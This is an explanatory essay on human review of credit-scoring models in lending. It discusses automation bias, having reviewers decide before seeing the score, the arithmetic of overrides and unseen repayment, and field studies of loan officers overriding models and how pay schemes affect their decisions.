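In the earlier example of the refused applicant with the wrong card limit, an explanation that compares this person with applicants at the pass mark lists card use first, so the reviewer asks for a card statement and finds the mistake within minutes. If the explanation uses all applicants for the comparison, it lists credit history and income first. The reviewer checks those, finds nothing wrong and confirms the refusal with more confidence than before.

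This could also work for a model of several hundred decision trees. The reviewer cannot verify the SHAP values, but can check the data they refer to. Showing the source and date of each entry beside its share of the score would help the reviewer notice outdated data, such as an old card limit. None of this helps with a fact that is missing from the file, such as a new job, because it has no share of the score.

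### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has written down a decision. Reviewers who see "refuse" first tend to read the file for reasons to refuse. If they have already decided, they have to compare their decision with the score, and any disagreement is a reason to look again.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming their own view. They cite three studies in which people who formed a view first could use the system more appropriately and decide more accurately, but they don't give the size of the effect. They also point out that experts usually form an opinion from the raw data first and want a system to confirm or challenge it, whereas most experiments show the recommendation straight away. Having reviewers form a view first is therefore a plausible remedy, but the evidence is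 thin, and a lender could not use these three studies to estimate how many wrong refusals it would prevent.

The time required is easier to estimate. The reviewer has to assess the whole file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. At the Austrian energy supplier, that would have taken at least 3,000 hours a month. A lender could reasonably use the method only for applicants who ask for a review, since they are fewer and often have new evidence.

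Having the reviewer decide before seeing the model's advice also doesn't prevent two kinds of error. A wrong card limit in the data will probably mislead both the reviewer and the model, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The reviewer's own prejudices can also affect the decision. The control group in the Commission's experiment decided without any advice and still favoured applicants from its own country.

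The lender must then decide what happens when the reviewer's answer differs from the model's. If reviewers may change their answer after seeing the score, it can still sway them, although the lender now has a record of the change. A ban on changes would stop careless reviewers from using the score to correct their mistakes. Letting reviewers change their answer with a short written reason seems the better compromise, provided the lender reads the reasons.

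That record could also help prove automation bias, because it shows what the reviewer would have decided without the score. A lender could hide the score at first in a random tenth of its reviews and compare the results. If reviewers confirm 97% of the refusals when they see the score from the start, but refuse only 80% of similar applications before seeing it, the score is changing about 17 decisions in every 100.

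Some of those changes may be improvements. To find out, the lender would have to check the disputed files against documents, or lend to some of the applicants and see whether they repay. Whether a decision was discriminatory is harder to settle. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that EU law has judged discrimination more by context than by statistics. The reviewer does not have to accept the vendor's measure of fairness, so even a careful comparison may not establish which decision was right.

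## Loan officers who can override the model

Unlike the professionals in the Commission's experiment, loan officers at work can speak to the applicant, and their employer gains or loses real money. Several field studies report how often loan officers overrode a model and how the loans turned out. Both figures are easy to misread.

### Fifty wrong recommendations in a thousand

Suppose the invented lender's model recommends 600 approvals and 400 refusals, and 50 of these 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A refusal is wrong here if the applicant would have repaid, and an approval is wrong if the applicant will not. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and overrides 58. Twenty of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation, but the other 38 reverse a right one:

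errors after review = 50 − 20 + 38 = 68

A second reviewer also overrides 58 recommendations, but corrects 38 errors and reverses 20 correct recommendations, which leaves 32 errors. Both reviewers override 5.8% of recommendations, so the override rate alone can't show whether a reviewer helps.

The first reviewer caught 40% of the wrong recommendations and left 96% of the right ones alone, which isn't obviously careless. But right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overriding even 4% of them added more errors than the corrections removed. The same reviewer would reduce errors if the model were less accurate. If it were wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, they would correct 80 wrong recommendations and reverse 32 right ones, leaving 152 errors.

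This favours reviews on request, as long as people with a mistake in their file are more likely to ask than other refused applicants. If 20 of 100 applicants who ask were wrongly refused, this reviewer would correct eight of those refusals and wrongly approve about three of the other 80 applicants.

### Repayment that nobody sees

Suppose the first reviewer turned 30 refusals into approvals, and 12 of those people repaid. The reviewer also turned 28 approvals into refusals, and 20 of those people would have repaid. A real lender couldn't know that last figure, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

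| | Before review | After review | Does the lender find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, but does not repay | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 30 | 38 | No |
| All errors | 50 | 68 | Only in part |

The lender sees defaults rise from 20 to 30 but never learns that it should have approved 38 of the people it rejected. A reviewer who only overrides approvals would look much better, because rejecting applicants the model approved can only reduce defaults, no matter how many of them would have repaid.

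A lender can estimate how many of the people it refuses would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them, which is expensive. If it assigns applications to officers at random, it can also compare strict officers with lenient ones. Their applicants are alike on average, so the extra people the lenient officers approve are roughly those the strict ones would refuse. If these people mostly repay, the strict officers are refusing too many. This comparison covers only borderline applicants, not those whom even the lenient officers refuse.

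Data errors, such as the old card limit, are easier to judge because correcting them is right whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small business owners. Loan officers decided its applications from 2016 to 2020, and a model decided all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers from other lenders and let them make the final decisions. A 24% cap on interest rates had limited how much more it could charge risky customers, and growing competition had pushed it to lend to a broader set of small businesses.

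The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation and must write down the reasons. This review would probably satisfy the British test of meaningful involvement.

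Chen and colleagues took 18,490 loans that 24 officers had approved in 2024 and estimated what the company would have earned by following the model, rather than comparing the company's three periods. The officers had granted 61% of these loans against the model's recommendation. They also set higher credit limits than the model recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average instead of 127,000), lower interest rates (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and longer terms. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the model. But the officers' changes reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans.

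The estimated gain depends heavily on how much customers would have borrowed under the model's lower limits. In the paper's worked example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit the customer would have borrowed half as much, earning the company 3,491 yuan. On that assumption, the officer's decision earned the company more. But the customer could have borrowed the same 100,000 under the model's limit. At the model's higher rate, that would have earned the company about 6,982 yuan, over 1,000 yuan more than it earned under the officer's decision.

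Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowing rises almost in step with the limit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because officers probably give higher limits to customers who want to borrow more. The paper also tests the opposite assumption, that customers borrow a fixed amount whatever their limit. Under that assumption, most of its findings about when officers add value are weaker, though several still hold.

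The researchers could not test the effect on defaults, because the company nearly always recovers the money it lent. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, or sue. About 16% of the loans still met the company's definition of default, a payment more than ten days late. Overriding the model to approve a loan therefore does not always help the applicant.

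They did not test fairness either. Chinese data protection rules prevent the company from keeping records of rejected applications, so the 61% is a share of approved loans, not of the model's refusals, and the officers may have reversed most of those refusals or only a few. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing records don't affect their results, because the officer and the model agreed in those cases. This is reasonable for measuring what officers add to the model, but the study has no information about people whom both turned down.

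Applicants want a review to include a conversation, a chance to add facts and a person who can approve the loan. Of the lenders in these studies, this one came closest to offering that, but it did so for every applicant before the first decision. Someone who requests a review elsewhere may face an officer who has to reverse a colleague's refusal.

### Disagreeing at the right time

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and could see the algorithm's reasons. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Tian Lu, reports that the officers were encouraged to question the AI.

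Joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone in all four combinations, according to the journal's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a few corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the arithmetic above suggests.

The evaluators did best when they noticed that the factors the algorithm highlighted did not fit together. A hypothetical example is a refusal with a long credit history and low card use listed as the main reasons. Showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them disagree in the right cases. When evaluators simply made decisions in a different way from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more often without improving the result.

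According to Lu, working together reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. Lu considers this a gain in fairness because wrongful refusals harm applicants. That is reasonable, but it does not show that women or minorities were treated more equally. Counting wrongful refusals also requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, and Lu does not explain in the interview how the researchers established this.

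In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a similar experiment at a large Asian microloan company, human evaluators reduced defaults compared with the machine alone only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. With both, they reconsidered cases more actively, connected new details with ones they had overlooked, and treated men and women more equally. The two experiments differ on whether reviewers help without that combination, so a lender would be wise to provide both.

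Looking for contradictions would not help the applicant with the wrong card limit, because a refusal for 60% card use makes sense if the figure is true. To find that mistake, the reviewer has to question the data as well as the reasoning.

### A slider for 428 suppliers

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on reviewers' discretion at 428 trade creditors, companies that deliver goods and let their business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a service whose model scores customers and recommends a credit line for each. From 30 November 2018, a random half could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended line. The others saw only the recommendation, but many could already depart from it to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, not people with a machine.

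The gap between actual and recommended credit grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider, but their total lending did not change. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, so they mostly used their discretion to back customers they thought the model had underrated.

Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved relative to the other group's, but only among private companies with no public accounts or social media presence. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for better-documented customers. When several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more orders. So an override that looks like a mistake when judged by defaults may have been a deliberate commercial choice.

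The study covers only five months and did not examine fairness between groups of people, since the borrowers were businesses. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The suppliers averaged more than 7,000 customers each and adjusted the size of credit lines, which is very different from a half-hour conversation about one refusal. The finding that people add most where the model has little data probably carries over to consumer lending, where the borrower might be someone who has just moved to the country. A person with a long and accurate credit record has less to gain from a reviewer's judgement.

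### A banker's name on the advice

Customers may also react to the mere presence of a person. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. These customers needed advice on which loans to fund.

The researchers trained a model on more than a million past loans. In 73% of test cases, it correctly predicted whether the borrower would default. Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, first alone and then after seeing the model's risk rating. They made the final decision and earned ten euros if a randomly chosen recommendation proved right.

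The bankers' final recommendations differed from the model's in 30% of cases and were three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the only choices were to invest or not, each change either corrected an error or introduced one. Out of every 100 recommendations, the bankers must therefore have corrected about 13 wrong ones and changed about 16 correct ones to wrong.

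The researchers avoided the problem of unseen repayment by using old loans with known outcomes. But all of those loans had been funded, so the bankers never had to judge the kind of applicant lenders turn away.

In the second stage, 130 bank customers decided whether to invest in ten loans, before and after receiving advice. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. Customers in the banker group were 15.5 percentage points more likely to end up following the advice. On the four loans where both groups got identical advice, 79% of decisions followed it when a banker was involved and 68% when the AI was the only source. The effect was clear only for riskier loans.

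A third group got the joint advice labelled as a banker's own, and followed it about as much as the group that knew about the AI. In a follow-up online experiment, people were more willing to follow the advice because they trusted the adviser emotionally, not because they thought the advice was more accurate. Following the advice helped in the bank experiment, where seven of the ten recommendations were right and the estimated payoff was about 45% higher with a banker involved. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could harm customers if the AI is unreliable.

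This result suggests that telling refused applicants "one of our employees has reviewed your application" may make them more willing to accept the refusal without making it any more likely to be right. The experiment measured how investors respond to advice, so this is only an inference. It is still a good reason for lenders to tell applicants what the reviewer checked, so that applicants can see what the reviewer missed.

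### What useful reviewers had

Reviewers did better when they knew something the model did not. In the Chinese study, officers added more profit when their notes recorded that the family would support the borrower, or explained a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. They did worst when the borrower also had loans elsewhere, a complicated case for which the model has plenty of data. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found something similar in a randomised experiment on car loans. An algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates, but the two performed alike on simple, low-risk loans. Together, these studies suggest that reviewers should look for missing or wrong facts and be slow to reweigh facts the model already has.

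To override a model well, a loan officer must know what information it used. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises laboratory experiments in which people tended to combine their own judgment with the algorithm's output in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this problem. A lender could easily list those inputs at the top of each file.

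Chen and colleagues also report that officers added less during the busiest hours and around public holidays, which they put down to tiredness. Less convincingly, they treat an officer's request for documents that the model had already processed as a sign of undue distrust of the algorithm. Loans with such a request earned less relative to the model, but that is not a reason to discourage checking. A reviewer has to ask for documents to discover that a card limit is out of date, and the link is no longer statistically significant once the researchers include all their other factors. All the factors together explain only about 3% of the variation in what officers add, so they are of little use for predicting whether a particular override is sound.

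How loan officers are paid also affects their decisions. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a bank that paid some of its officers by the volume of loans they made. These officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate on their loans rose by 24% because they overlooked unfavourable information that was not in the figures. In experiments with commercial bank loan officers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, found that strong performance pay led to more careful screening and more profitable lending, while permissive pay schemes distorted the officers' judgement of risk.

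In July 2024 the Chinese company began to evaluate officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their recent loans. Previously it had not explicitly counted loan quality. Before the change, officers did markedly worse than the model with borrowers from their own home province, probably because they were too lenient, and afterwards this effect largely disappeared. But their results became worse in busy hours and with borrowers who had other loans. There was no comparison group, and the company separated its loan department from its sales side at around the same time, so the new incentives may not have caused all of these changes.

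Another weakness of paying reviewers according to repayment is that they lose no bonus when they refuse a reliable applicant. Such pay may also discourage them from looking for bias. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers on real loans of $10,000. Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. When their bonus depended on repayment, they still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations.

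Overrides do not necessarily help the people whom a model treats badly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lender overrides are either no better than random or systematically favour groups that already have an advantage. The officers' leniency towards people from their own province fits that pattern, but the smaller gender gap at the Asian microloan company does not. Which groups benefit seems to depend on the information reviewers see and what their employer rewards.

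For reviews that applicants request, a lender could pay its reviewers a fixed salary and have a colleague check a random sample of the refusals they confirm against the applicants' documents. The colleague would not need to know whether the applicants would have repaid. A reviewer who confirmed a refusal without noticing the old card limit could then be held responsible for the mistake, which the default rate would never reveal because refused applicants receive no loan.
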